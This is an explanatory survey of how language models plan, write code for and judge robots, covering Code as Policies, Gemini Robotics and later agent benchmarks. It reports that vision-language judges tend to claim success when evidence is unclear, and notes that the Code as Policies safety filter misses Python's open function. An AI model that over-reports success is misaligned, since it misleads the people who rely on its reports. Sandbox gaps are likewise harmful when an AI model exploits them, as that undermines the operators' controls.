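Many robot developers now use vision-language models to judge whether a robot succeeded, but the models are still unreliable at this. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on recordings of 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model judges correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. It did well when seeing which object had moved was enough to tell whether the attempt had succeeded. No model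 scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a part is fully seated.

Navasardyan and colleagues found in the models' written reasoning a tendency to report success when the evidence was unclear, and more reasoning didn't eliminate it. For a planner like Inner Monologue, false reports of success are worse than false reports of failure. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, so newer models may do better. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report progress on a related problem for Google's July 2026 robot planner, which watches live video. The planner identified the fifth of a task that a video frame came from with 57.4% accuracy, compared with about 20% for guessing.

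Training a judge for a particular robot helps a great deal on that robot. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a model on about 52,600 recorded attempts, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on new attempts by the same type of arm. On recordings from other laboratories and robots, it was no better than the general model it started from. It would rank a successful attempt above a failed one about 89% of the time, compared with about 90% for the general model.

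A model that judges the robot's work can help even if it makes mistakes. In *Guardian* (2025), a trained judge checked the robot's work, passed its explanation of any failure back for replanning and allowed up to three retries. Average success rose from 45% to 54%. A general model that hadn't been trained on robot failures confused successes with failures so often that the robot got worse at tasks that had been going well.

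## Code as Policies: the language model writes the robot's program

SayCan and Inner Monologue can only choose among existing skills. To move a drink can "a bit to the right", either system would need a specific skill for that. In September 2022, a Google team that included several people from both projects avoided this limit by having the language model write a short Python program for each instruction. The program gets object positions from the robot's perception software, does any arithmetic the instruction requires, and passes the resulting numbers to movement functions. Liang and colleagues called the method Code as Policies ("policy" in robotics usually means whatever turns observations into actions).

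In Code as Policies, the language model sets details such as distances and speeds, which SayCan's developers had fixed inside each skill. One program in the paper drives a robot to the right at a speed of 0.1 until an apple comes into view. When the next instruction was to do it again "but faster, to the left, and with a banana", the model wrote a program that drives the robot in the opposite direction at 0.2, a speed no person had chosen.

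### What the prompt contains

The prompt looks like the beginning of a Python file. It opens with hints, mainly import statements that name the available functions. For example, `get_pos` returns an object's position, and `put_first_on_second` picks up an object and puts it on a second object or at a given position. Worked examples follow, each with an instruction written as a comment (a line that starts with # and that Python ignores) and the code that carries it out. The prompt ends with a list of the objects in the scene and the user's instruction, again as a comment. Programmers often describe a piece of code in a comment just above it, so the model is likely to continue with code that does what the comment describes.

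The model was a version of Codex, set to pick the most probable token every time. The software added each instruction and its program to the prompt, which let users refer back with requests like "undo that".

The team wrote five prompts for the tabletop robot. One is for handling the user's instruction, and the others are for identifying the object a phrase refers to, turning a phrase into a position, answering questions about the scene, and writing missing functions. Liang and colleagues explain on the project's website that the generated code connects these parts through function calls with arguments in ordinary language. A program might contain `parse_obj('the left most block')`, which calls the language model again while the program runs.

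### A block moved 5 cm at a time

The program below follows one in the paper, apart from a reworded instruction and different objects:

```
# while the green block is left of the bowl, shift it right in 5 cm steps
while get_pos('green block')[0] < get_pos('bowl')[0]:
    target = get_pos('green block') + [0.05, 0]
    put_first_on_second('green block', target)
```

The first line is the instruction, and the model wrote the rest. In the second line, `get_pos` returns two coordinates for each object, and `[0]` selects the left-right one. The loop runs while the block's coordinate is smaller than the bowl's. The third line takes the block's current position and adds 0.05 to only the left-right coordinate. The fourth has the arm pick up the block and put it down at the new position. Python then returns to the second line and looks up both positions again.

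With invented positions, the program would run like this:

| Pass | Block | Bowl | Is the block further left? | Where the arm puts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.22 | Yes | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.22 | Yes | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.22 | Yes | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.22 | No | The program ends |

The prompt for this program had only two examples, and neither contained a loop or a distance in centimetres. The model added the loop and converted 5 cm to 0.05, which is correct only if the robot uses metres.

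Because the program looks up the positions on every pass, it can recover from some failures without another model call. If the block slips out of the gripper on the first pass, the program finds it still at 0.10 on the next pass and tries again. Inner Monologue needed a failure report and a new decision by the planner to do the same. But nothing limits the number of passes, so the arm would keep trying indefinitely to lift a block that is too heavy. The second pass also puts the centre of the block 2 cm from the centre of the bowl. If both are the same distance from the robot, the block lands on the bowl, which the user may not have wanted.

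### Writing the missing functions

Liang and colleagues encouraged the model to call functions that did not exist yet, much as a programmer might sketch the main steps first and fill in the details later. Their software then completed the program:

1. It converts the program into an abstract syntax tree, a representation of the code's structure, and finds every function the program calls.
2. It compares these with the functions that are already available.
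3. For each missing one, it calls the language model with the prompt for writing functions.
4. It checks the new function in the same way, since that may call missing functions too.

In one case, a program called a function that didn't exist to find objects larger than a certain size. The model wrote that function, which called another missing function to get an object's area. The model then wrote the area function using `get_obj_bbox_xyxy`, which the robot already had. The prompt didn't specify what `get_obj_bbox_xyxy` returned, but the model correctly inferred from the name that it gave the coordinates of two opposite corners of a box around the object.

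The team tested this approach, called hierarchical code generation, on RoboCodeGen, a set of 37 robot-related programming problems with human-written tests. The best model's score rose from 81% to 95%. The smallest model's rose only from 3% to 5%, so the method depends on a model that can already program fairly well.

On HumanEval, a general programming test, the best model's score rose from 45.7% to 53.0%. Most of the gain came from adding two worked examples to the prompt, which alone raised the score to 50.6%. The model called an undefined function in only 6.5% of the problems.

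### Results with simulated and real robots

The simulated tests used a table with ten coloured blocks and ten bowls. Eight tasks had multiple steps, such as putting blocks in matching bowls, and six were spatial, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line. The tests compared Code as Policies with a language model that planned in plain language and with CLIPort, the policy from the Inner Monologue experiments, this time trained on 30,000 demonstrations. Each task had 50 runs.

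| Type of task | CLIPort | Plain-language planner | Code as Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step, all familiar | 79% | 86% | 97% |
| Multi-step, new objects or places | 37% | 88% | 98% |
| Multi-step, new instructions as well | 0% | 64% | 80% |
| Spatial, all familiar | 97% | Not applicable | 89% |
| Spatial, new objects or places | 0% | Not applicable | 73% |
| Spatial, new instructions as well | About 0% | Not applicable | 62% |

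CLIPort was better at the spatial tasks it had trained on and almost useless for new ones. The plain-language planner could not attempt the spatial tasks because they required exact coordinates.

Another experiment helps explain why code is useful for such tasks. Liang and colleagues gave the model the coordinates of everything on the table and asked it 51 questions about choosing an object or calculating a position. It got 35% right when it answered directly, 58% when it first reasoned step by step in words, and 98% when it wrote code and Python did the calculation.

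Code as Policies gives examples of successful runs on real robots instead of success rates. An arm drew shapes on a whiteboard and rearranged objects on a table, and a mobile robot worked in a kitchen. The paper attributes many of the failures to the object detectors, one of which found blocks more reliably when given the word "square".

The model could also write simple controllers. For a simulated arm, it wrote a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, a function that computed joint torques from the position error and the velocity. The function worked, although it ignored gravity and the prompt had to mention this type of control. The model could therefore write code for almost any level of the robot's software if the developers supplied the necessary functions.

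### What the safety check covers

The software won't run a program that contains an import statement, a name that begins with two underscores, or a call to `exec` or `eval`. An import could load Python's tools for deleting files or contacting other computers. Names that begin with two underscores give access to Python's internals, including another way to import. `exec` and `eval` run text as code, so a program could use them to run a forbidden command assembled from harmless-looking pieces.

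These rules block most Python code that could damage the computer or take it over. They may not block all of it, because the published list doesn't include Python's built-in `open` function, which can overwrite files.

The rules don't restrict movement. A program can use only permitted calls and still put a knife where someone's hand is resting, or set a speed of 2.0 instead of 0.2. The controller's own limits might catch the wrong speed, but they wouldn't catch the dangerous placement of the knife.

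Reviewing every possible action in advance is also much harder than it was for SayCan. A 1 m by 0.5 m table has about 500,000 positions to the nearest millimetre, so a single call that moves one object has more versions than anyone could review, even before the program adds loops or further calls.

Liang and colleagues wrote that their approach assumes every instruction is feasible and that "we cannot tell if a response will be correct a priori". Two months later, Liang and Zeng's blog post *Robots That Write Their Own Code* (2022) warned that the programs could cause unintended behaviour on real hardware unless someone checks each one. They suggested restricting which movement functions a program can use, but added that new combinations of known functions might still be unsafe. SayCan's fixed list had the same limitation.

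A more recent survey, *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), sums up the point as "Code is a representation, not a guarantee". A program carries out a mistaken goal just as reliably as a correct one. Judging a plan's physical effects requires a different kind of checker.

### Three early variations

*ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) described a similar method in the same month. Its prompt was also written as Python, with imported actions, a list of objects and three example programs. Its main addition was assertions, which are conditions that should hold before an action. For instance, if the robot isn't close to the salmon, the program has it find the salmon before trying to grab it. Assertions serve much the same purpose as preconditions in PDDL, but the language model writes them for each plan.

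In five runs of each of ten chores in VirtualHome, ProgPrompt completed 40% of runs with Codex and 34% with GPT-3. The January 2022 method, which matched free text to allowed steps, completed none. That method had done far better in its original study, but Singh and colleagues used a stricter test that required the simulated home to end in exactly the right state. Without assertions and explanatory comments, GPT-3's score fell from 34% to 18%.

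GPT-3 never succeeded at five of the ten chores, including microwaving salmon. It threw away an apple every time, after an example about throwing away a lime. On a real arm, Singh and colleagues had to leave out the assertions because they couldn't reliably track the state of the scene. That robot completed seven of nine runs using a single pick-and-place function. The gripper caused one failure, and the planner caused the other by treating a soup can as a bottle.

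*ChatGPT for Robotics* (Vemprala, Bonatti and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) added a conversation between the model and a person who reviews the code. The developer writes a small library of clearly named functions. ChatGPT then writes a program, the user reads it or tries it in a simulator, and the two revise it. The program runs on the robot only after the user is satisfied.

One of their examples shows why the review matters. A user asked for a program that would fly a drone towards a goal, turn it whenever an obstacle was within 10 metres, and then move it in the direction it was facing. ChatGPT's first program turned the drone but calculated the next step from its original heading. It also passed that heading in degrees to cosine and sine functions that expect radians. The user noticed that the program wasn't using the current heading, and ChatGPT corrected it. A check for imports and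 forbidden names would have missed both mistakes, because the program still produces a valid position. Vemprala and colleagues concluded that a person needs to monitor such a robot and be ready to intervene.

Both of these methods still relied on ready-made movement functions. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *VoxPoser*, tried to do without them. Their system has GPT-4 write code that fills a three-dimensional grid, 100 cells along each side, with values for where the gripper should and shouldn't go. For "open the top drawer and watch out for the vase", the code finds both objects with image models, then gives the area around the drawer handle high values and the area around the vase low ones. A motion planner looks for a path p₁, p₂, … that minimises

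F = −Σ V(pⱼ)

where V(pⱼ) is the value of the grid at the j-th point. Other grids set the gripper's speed and rotation and whether it is open.

Five times a second, the robot moves to the first point of the path and plans again. It can replan this quickly because the code stays the same throughout a step, so it doesn't need to call GPT-4 again. If somebody moves the vase, the grid values move with it. However, the planner treats the instruction to watch out for the vase only as a penalty to weigh against reaching the handle, and it gives the attraction grid twice the weight of the avoidance grid.

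### How much the supplied functions contribute

In all of this early work except VoxPoser, people had written functions that handled much of the difficulty. For example, `put_first_on_second` performs the grasp, the movement along a path and the release in a single call. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such functions help by testing 12 models on seven simulated tasks, with 100 trials per condition. Average success fell steadily as they replaced these functions with basic ones for finding an object's outline or calculating joint angles.

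For comparison, seven of the researchers wrote programs with the same basic functions and averaged 88.5%. No model matched that in one attempt, but the comparison favored the researchers, who could test and debug their programs before the evaluation.

Error messages helped, as did allowing several attempts within a trial. Adding camera images to the conversation lowered success compared with error messages alone, but having a vision-language model describe in words what had changed raised it. Inner Monologue had used the same kind of description four years earlier. Fu and colleagues built an agent, CaP-Agent0, that combined these descriptions with a small library of functions taken from successful programs. At each turn, models wrote nine candidate programs and another model merged them. The agent did about as well as the human-written programs, or better, on four of the seven tasks.

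The researchers also trained a small open model on three of the tasks in simulation, rewarding it when its programs worked. The model's success rate at stacking cubes with a real arm rose from 12% to 76%, compared with 84% for a human-written program.

### Agents that repair their own programs

A language model can often write a correct robot program if it has enough attempts, but the system then needs a way to identify the correct one. On HumanEval, Liang and colleagues found that at least one of 100 attempts was right for 95.7% of problems, compared with 39.8% for a single attempt. They couldn't use repeated attempts this way on a robot because a new instruction comes without tests to pick out the correct program. Li, Luo and colleagues argue in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) that robot-programming agents are increasingly limited by a lack of trustworthy evidence about what a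 program does.

Testing is therefore a large part of how the strongest recent systems work. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system built at NVIDIA, records the inputs, results and images for each call a program makes. A coding agent uses this record to look for the cause of a failure, then changes the program and runs it again. In one task, a simulated robot could see a radio on a table but repeatedly failed to drive up to it. The record showed that the chosen stopping points were too close to the table for the collision-avoidance software to accept. The agent rewrote the program to try other directions and saved the solution as a skill for later tasks.

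On LIBERO-Pro, a set of tabletop tasks with changed object positions or instructions, the agent practised each task on 15 layouts. The team tested the agent's final program on 50 new layouts. With Claude Opus 4.6, average success was 14% without the detailed records, 62% with them, and 72% when the agent also explored several different programs at once. With Claude Opus 5.5, the agent reached 99% across 80 tasks. CaP-Agent0, which did not practise beforehand, averaged about 18% on a comparable set.

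These scores depend heavily on practice. When the agent had to write programs for longer tasks it hadn't practised, using skills from other tasks, it succeeded 31% of the time with Opus 4.6. Success also depends on the model, ranging from 15% with GPT-6 Luna to 99% with Opus 5.5 on one group of ten tasks.

Better models also found solutions that the researchers hadn't anticipated. In one task, the robot had to push a plate to a stove with a bowl and a box in the way. Opus 5.5's program first pushed both objects aside and succeeded in 84% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's program lifted the plate over them and succeeded in 62%. The test only measured whether the plate arrived, so if the bowl had been full of soup, the scores would not have shown that pushing it aside was the worse choice.

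High scores in simulation also depend on the agent being able to start again. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight coding agents on 456 simulated tasks after removing the easier ones. On 391 of these, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 77% of the time with full access to the simulator and unlimited resets, but only 30% of the time with just the robot's sensors and, in most tasks, no resets.

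In separate runs, the team restored advantages to the restricted version, where Astra scored 28%. Exact object positions raised the score to 45%, unlimited resets to 53%, and both together to 68%. A household robot can't reset after breaking a glass, so the restricted scores are the better guide to how these agents would do on a task they haven't practised.

The agents could choose how to control the robot, and they didn't always write programs. When the simulation paused for them to think, the agents in 61% of the attempts sampled by Wang and colleagues sent one short movement at a time and checked the result before choosing the next. When the simulation kept running, they used a program in 97% of the sampled attempts, since a program can react much faster than a language model.

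### Programs that run without the model

Keeping a large model involved throughout a task can make a real robot very slow. In an experiment by Lu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra used ready-made tools to try to solve a Rubik's Cube with two robot arms. It failed in its first, 51-minute session, then solved differently scrambled cubes in 39 and 77 minutes.

*ACE-CaP-0* (2026) describes the opposite arrangement, in which a coding agent develops a program for one task and then takes no further part. During development, the agent can test the program on the robot, try ideas in simulation, or ask a person to guide the arms through the task. The team then freezes the program and runs it 30 times. Across eight real tasks, some of which needed two arms, the frozen programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials (92.1%). Average times ranged from about one minute to just over two.

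This shows that for a repeated task, people can have good evidence that a program works before they rely on it. The team got that evidence by running the programs, so the result is consistent with the 2022 statement that correctness can't be known in advance. Simulation alone may not provide such evidence. For plugging in a charger, an agent that could use both simulation and real tests produced a program that worked in all 30 trials. Another agent refined its program only in simulation, and that program failed every time on the robot, before grasping the plug. The simulated images were cleaner than real ones, and the simulated depth sensor lacked the real one's blind spot at close range. The team developed only one program under each condition, so smaller differences between conditions could be due to chance.

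Frozen programs are also starting to compete with trained policies. In *Pixel Code Policy* (2026), a coding agent studied dozens of demonstrations and wrote a program that converted camera images directly into movements. Such programs had a higher average success rate than the neural policies they were compared with, both across 15 real tasks and across all 50 tasks of a simulated benchmark. Each decision took less than 19 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

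*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) divides the work between two agents. A programming agent writes a set of tools and keeps only the versions that pass its tests. A second agent then chooses a tool and its settings while the robot is working. The result resembles SayCan's fixed list of skills, except that a model wrote the skills and can adjust them. Text that reaches the second agent can affect its choice of tool and settings, but not the tool's code. In ACE-CaP-0, no planner reads such text once the program is running.

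## Gemini Robotics: one model gives another its orders in sentences

In SayCan and Code as Policies, the planner's output had to exactly match a skill on a list or a function in an API. In Gemini Robotics 1.5, which Google DeepMind released in September 2025, the planner writes an ordinary sentence and a second model turns it into movement. Developers no longer have to write a function for each thing the robot might do, but the second model can now receive any sentence as an order.

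### Two earlier models that see and act

Researchers at Google and the Technical University of Berlin presented PaLM-E in March 2023. It could plan from images as well as text, whereas SayCan's language model never received camera images. PaLM-E joined an image model to PaLM, the language model SayCan had used. The image model turned each picture into vectors the same size as PaLM's token vectors, and PaLM-E inserted them among the vectors for the prompt's words. PaLM-E still answered in text, so the robot needed separate skills to carry out its plans.

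RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in July 2023, also generated the robot's movements as text. Its developers started with models that could already answer questions about images and trained them further on robot recordings, with each movement written as a string of eight numbers. One number marks whether the task is over, six describe how the gripper should shift and rotate, and the last sets how far it opens. The model could therefore predict a movement the same way it predicted a word. In situations that the robot recordings didn't cover, RT-2 succeeded in 62% of trials, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. Its developers called it a vision-language-action model, a term still used for models of this kind.

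The largest version of RT-2 could produce only one to three movements a second. A model big enough to plan well tends to be too slow to steer an arm smoothly, which is a good reason to divide the work between two models.

### An orchestrator that uses the other model as a tool

Both halves of the 2025 system are versions of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Google DeepMind's technical report, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), calls the upper half the orchestrator. It is a VLM named Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (ER for "embodied reasoning"), with extra training in planning, spatial judgement and estimating task progress. The lower half is a VLA with the same name as the report, Gemini Robotics 1.5.

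The orchestrator uses the VLA as one tool among several, in much the same way as it uses web search. It sends the VLA an instruction, follows the result through the cameras, decides when the step is finished and sends the next instruction. The technical report illustrates this with a user who asks a robot to pack for a trip to London:

| Stage | Text | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London" | User |
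| Background | A travel itinerary and a recent weather forecast | Outside sources, which the orchestrator consults with the user's permission |
| Instruction | "pack the rain jacket into the luggage" | Orchestrator |
| Segment of a few seconds | "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe" | VLA |
| Single motion | "move the gripper to the left", "close the gripper" | VLA |
| Movement | None | VLA |

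The VLA can turn a segment directly into movement without first breaking it into single motions. The orchestrator passes down a sentence where the task program in a conventional stack would have passed down the name of a routine or a numerical target.

The instruction about the jacket doesn't include the forecast or the reason for packing it. If the orchestrator mistakenly reads the forecast for London, Ontario, the VLA can't detect the mistake and will pack for the wrong city.

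Some ordinary chores require the robot to look things up. Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* gives the example of sorting objects into compost, recycling and trash, for which the robot needs the local rules. Any page the orchestrator opens becomes part of its prompt, along with the user's request.

The orchestrator also checks whether the robot has succeeded, as the success detector did in Inner Monologue. A single camera may not be enough. In one of Google's test scenes, the robot had to move a packet of biscuits from a basket to a shelf next to a blue bowl, and no one camera showed whether it had done so. Speed matters too, because a correct answer is useless if it arrives after the arm has moved on. For its real-time test, Google sampled recordings at five frames a second and simulated each model's delay. It scored each frame using the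 latest answer the model had finished by then, so slow models lost marks for outdated answers. Many models took too long to be practical.

### Notes that the VLA writes to itself

The VLA can also write text before it moves the robot, a step Google calls "thinking". Given an instruction and the current images, it writes a short passage, adds the passage to its context and then outputs a movement. The system works without anyone reading the passage.

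In one recorded run, an Apollo humanoid made by Apptronik packed objects into a white bag. Each note named the next step and then described the motion. The first step was to pick up a yellow tennis ball with the left hand, and the motion description covered the arms, wrists and head. Once the hand held the ball, the next step changed to putting it in the bag. Later, a water bottle slipped out of the right hand and landed near the left one. The next note was to pick it up with the left hand. One model handled both detection and planning in this recovery, while Inner Monologue needed a separate detector and planner.

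In Google's tests, the same VLA got further through multi-step tasks, such as sorting clothes by colour, with thinking on than with it off. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* attributes the gain to splitting one hard translation into two easier ones. The model first uses what it learned from text and images to turn "sort the clothes" into a short step, such as "move the gripper to the left". It then turns that step into a movement, which is easier to learn than turning the original request directly into a movement.

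The notes also let a person read what the robot is about to do, though the evidence for this is qualitative, mainly example runs like the one with the bag. The same model produces a note and the movement that follows, but nothing guarantees that they match. The notes are therefore better treated as a useful forecast of the movement than as a record of what caused it.

### How much the orchestrator adds

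Google compared three systems on eight long tasks, using two kinds of two-armed robot. The first system was the thinking VLA alone. The second used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model without the extra robotics training, as its orchestrator, and the third used ER 1.5. Three tasks needed a web search, including one involving a nut allergy and one involving the ingredients for a mushroom risotto. Two required the robot to remember how objects were arranged and put them back. Another, putting blocks in a drawer, had nine steps.

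The progress score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. The VLA alone scored at most 44%, while the system with ER 1.5 often came close to 80%. On the more complex tasks, ER 1.5 scored nearly twice as high as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The VLA was at an obvious disadvantage on tasks that required information from the web. The team had also trained the VLA further on one of the two robots to make it more reliable at long tasks, so not all of these scores are for the original model.

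Google also sorted the failures by cause:

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as orchestrator | ER 1.5 as orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan, or wrong instruction to the VLA | 25.5% | 9% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA did not complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Failures fell by 22.5 percentage points, and better plans and instructions account for 16.5 of those points. Both systems used the same VLA, yet its own failures also dropped, from 13% to 9%. The steps it received may have been easier to carry out, but a difference this size could also be chance.

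The VLA handles unfamiliar instructions better than it handles new movements. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, lists a progress score of 0.83 for familiar situations and 0.76 for unfamiliar instructions, which include paraphrases, typing errors and other languages. The score falls to 0.54 when the situation requires new or adapted movements. An orchestrator can therefore easily write an instruction that the VLA understands but can't carry out. SayCan's value functions gave such steps a low score before the robot tried them. In Gemini Robotics, the orchestrator may get no sign of the problem until the step fails.

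The same VLA weights controlled three quite different robots: the two-armed ALOHA, a pair of Franka arms, and the Apollo humanoid. Some skills carried over between them, so ALOHA could do tasks for which Google had collected data only on the Franka arms. The orchestrator can therefore send much the same sentence to different robots. Google's method for encouraging this transfer helped the humanoid least, probably because its body differs most from the others.

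### Live video, more tools and several robots

Google replaced both models in July 2026. The new orchestrator, Gemini Robotics ER 2, accepts streamed video, sound and text. Hansen and Xu report that it can plan the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one. Earlier versions tended to pause between steps to plan.

Developers declare in advance which tools ER 2 can use. A tool can be a VLA that takes any sentence, or an ordinary function with fixed arguments. In Google's demonstration with Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, the tools were Spot's existing functions for navigating and moving its arm, and the robot fetched popcorn on request. A developer can therefore still limit a robot to reviewed functions, much as SayCan's designers did, by not declaring a VLA.

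Hansen and Xu found that ER 2 did better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, in all three setups they compared: with a VLA on a real robot, with a VLA in simulation, and with a person operating the robot by remote control. The third is a good test of planning because a competent human operator removes most of the failures caused by clumsy movement.

The new orchestrator also has to find the moment when something happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee into a cup. It was 91.3% accurate at this, with an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. That error is small enough for deciding when to start the next chore, but when pouring coffee it could leave the cup underfilled or overflowing.

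ER 2 can coordinate several robots, such as a humanoid and a pair of fixed arms that hand objects to each other. Each robot can then receive text that originated with another, so a bad instruction can spread to more robots.

The VLA released at the same time, Gemini Robotics 2, controls a humanoid's whole body, while the previous version controlled only the upper half. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes someone asking an Apollo 2 to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walks to the table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the bin. Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster. A smaller version of the model runs on the robot without a network connection, and Google typically needed fewer than 200 examples to adapt it to a new two-armed robot.

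Success depended a great deal on the hand. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the rates from Google's announcement:

| Hand | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five fingers | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Five fingers | Tying a trash bag | 44% |
| Five fingers | Ziplock bag task | 40% |
| Five fingers | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
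| Five fingers | Dustpan task | 32% |
| Two-fingered gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| Two-fingered gripper | Sorting tools into kits | 78.9% |
| Two-fingered gripper | General pick-and-place | 74.2% |

Hansen and Xu say ER 2 can verify when a light bulb has been tightened or a trash bag tied. With a five-fingered hand, the VLA fails at both tasks more often than it succeeds, so it is very useful that the orchestrator can detect a failure and order another attempt.

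Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to use the robotics models for safety-critical work. It names healthcare, transportation, and any other area where a malfunction could foreseeably lead to "death, personal injury, or property damage". Read literally, this rules out much of what people want robots to do, since a humanoid could injure someone just by dropping a watering can on their foot.

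### Gemini Robotics 2.5 on a production line

Google released the next VLA in November 2026. Parada (2026) presents it in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as the company's most capable VLA, with better dexterity, reliability and safety. According to Google's figures, summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the company tested the model on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying bows on gift boxes and pipetting liquids. Google reported that success rates rose by 30% to 100%, depending on the type of task, and that the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

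These are relative gains, so a 100% rise could mean going from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), another Chinese report on the release, gives some absolute success rates. Closing the lid of a toolbox rose from 0% to 93%, moving a hanging mug to a table from 29% to 75%, and sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush from 0% to 52%. The mug task's relative gain is more than 150%, so the range of 30% to 100% presumably refers to averages over groups of tasks. Gemini Robotics 2 scored 32% on a dustpan task in July, so the 0% must come from a different robot, a harder version of the task or an older model, and the improvement since July is probably smaller than 52 points.

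The model has also controlled robots in car factories. At two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany, Apollo 2 robots picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed them. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), a Gemini Robotics ER model tracked the workflow while 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Google reported a success rate of 96%.

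This trial is the best evidence so far that the two-model design can do useful work outside a laboratory, but it is hard to interpret. According to 凤凰网, Google described it as a proof of concept and didn't disclose how long it ran, how many attempts there were or how fast the line moved. It is also unclear whether the 96% applies to each part or to a whole container. If it applies to each part, a container of ten parts would be entirely correct about 66% of the time (0.96^10), unless the robot detected and corrected its own mistakes.

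### Designs that pass a vector instead

Other companies also pair a slow model with a fast one but don't pass text between them. In Helix, which the humanoid maker Figure presented in February 2025, a VLM with 7 billion parameters processes the camera images and the user's request seven to nine times a second. It passes a vector to a much smaller network, which sets targets for the robot's upper body 200 times a second. Figure trained the two together, without assigning a meaning to any number in the vector. Training settled on whatever values helped the small network reproduce the recorded movements.

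Helix 02, from January 2026, extended this to the whole body and added a third, lowest-level network that runs 1,000 times a second to keep the robot balanced. NVIDIA's GR00T N1, from March 2025, has a similar split between a VLM and a faster action network, but its VLM passes on a whole series of vectors. NVIDIA kept this arrangement in GR00T N1.6 later that year, with a newer VLM. For GR00T N2, which it previewed in March 2026, NVIDIA switched to a "world action model", which predicts both the robot's movement and how the scene will look.

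All of these systems still take their instructions in words, and their training data also contains text. For Helix, for example, Figure gave a VLM recordings of people operating the robot and had it write the instruction that would have led to the actions in each one. Text therefore still influences the robot even when one model no longer passes sentences to the other.

Instructions are easier for people to inspect as sentences than as vectors. An engineer can log the instruction "pack the rain jacket into the luggage", search for it after something goes wrong, or have a program hold back any instruction that mentions a knife until someone approves it. None of this works directly on a vector. A developer could train another model to translate the vectors into words, but would then have to find out how often it was wrong.

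Using sentences also makes either half replaceable. Hansen and Xu say ER 2 can hand over movement to any VLA, and in one of their tests a person took the VLA's place. Only the network trained with Helix's vector can interpret it, so replacing either half of Helix would require further training.

A vector, however, can carry details that are tedious to put into words, such as exactly where to grip a crumpled jacket, and it can change several times a second. A sentence leaves such details to the VLA, so a readable instruction only partly describes what will happen. "Put the cup on the table" could result in a gentle landing or a broken cup, and a filter that checks only the sentence can't distinguish between them.

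### Tests by people outside Google

Google's comparisons use its own tasks and robots. *Butter-Bench*, by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in practical jobs, is an independent test of the upper half of the design, the model that gives the orders. Language models directed a robot through household deliveries, with "pass the butter" as the main example. In October 2025, the best model scored 40%, compared with 95% for people.

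The paper *Butter-Bench* (2025) described Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as the state of the art in orchestrating robots, but found that training in embodied reasoning didn't improve a model's score. Google had found that the same kind of training cut planning failures from 25.5% to 9%. Both results may well be right, because the tasks were different. Google's mostly involved handling objects within reach of a fixed pair of arms, while the models in *Butter-Bench* had the most trouble with planning routes in several stages and understanding what people nearby needed. Training a model to point at the rim of a bowl may do little to improve either skill.

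Those models are now more than a year old, but RoboColiseum, a set of simulated robot tasks, has scores for much newer ones. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports the October 2026 results. Four general-purpose models controlled robots through the same software, with the same tasks and instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% overall and GPT-6 Astra 75.99%, which is effectively a tie. GPT-6.1 Sol came third and Gemini 4 Argon last.

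All four did far better than specialised robot policies at following instructions and understanding space, but worse than one specialised policy, Paimon, at tasks such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. This pattern fits the division of labour in Gemini Robotics quite well, with a general model on top and a specialised one below.

In the test, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. After someone added a one-sentence hint about gripping the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands.

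Further runs tested the models without certain kinds of information. Without reports on how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%. The average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and the average time from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. Without a record of earlier steps, the robot put a block into a box in two of four layouts instead of all four. In both failures, it picked up the block, then repeated the same unsuccessful attempt to place it. Four layouts is a very small sample, but Inner Monologue reported results in the same direction in 2022 with a far weaker model as the planner.

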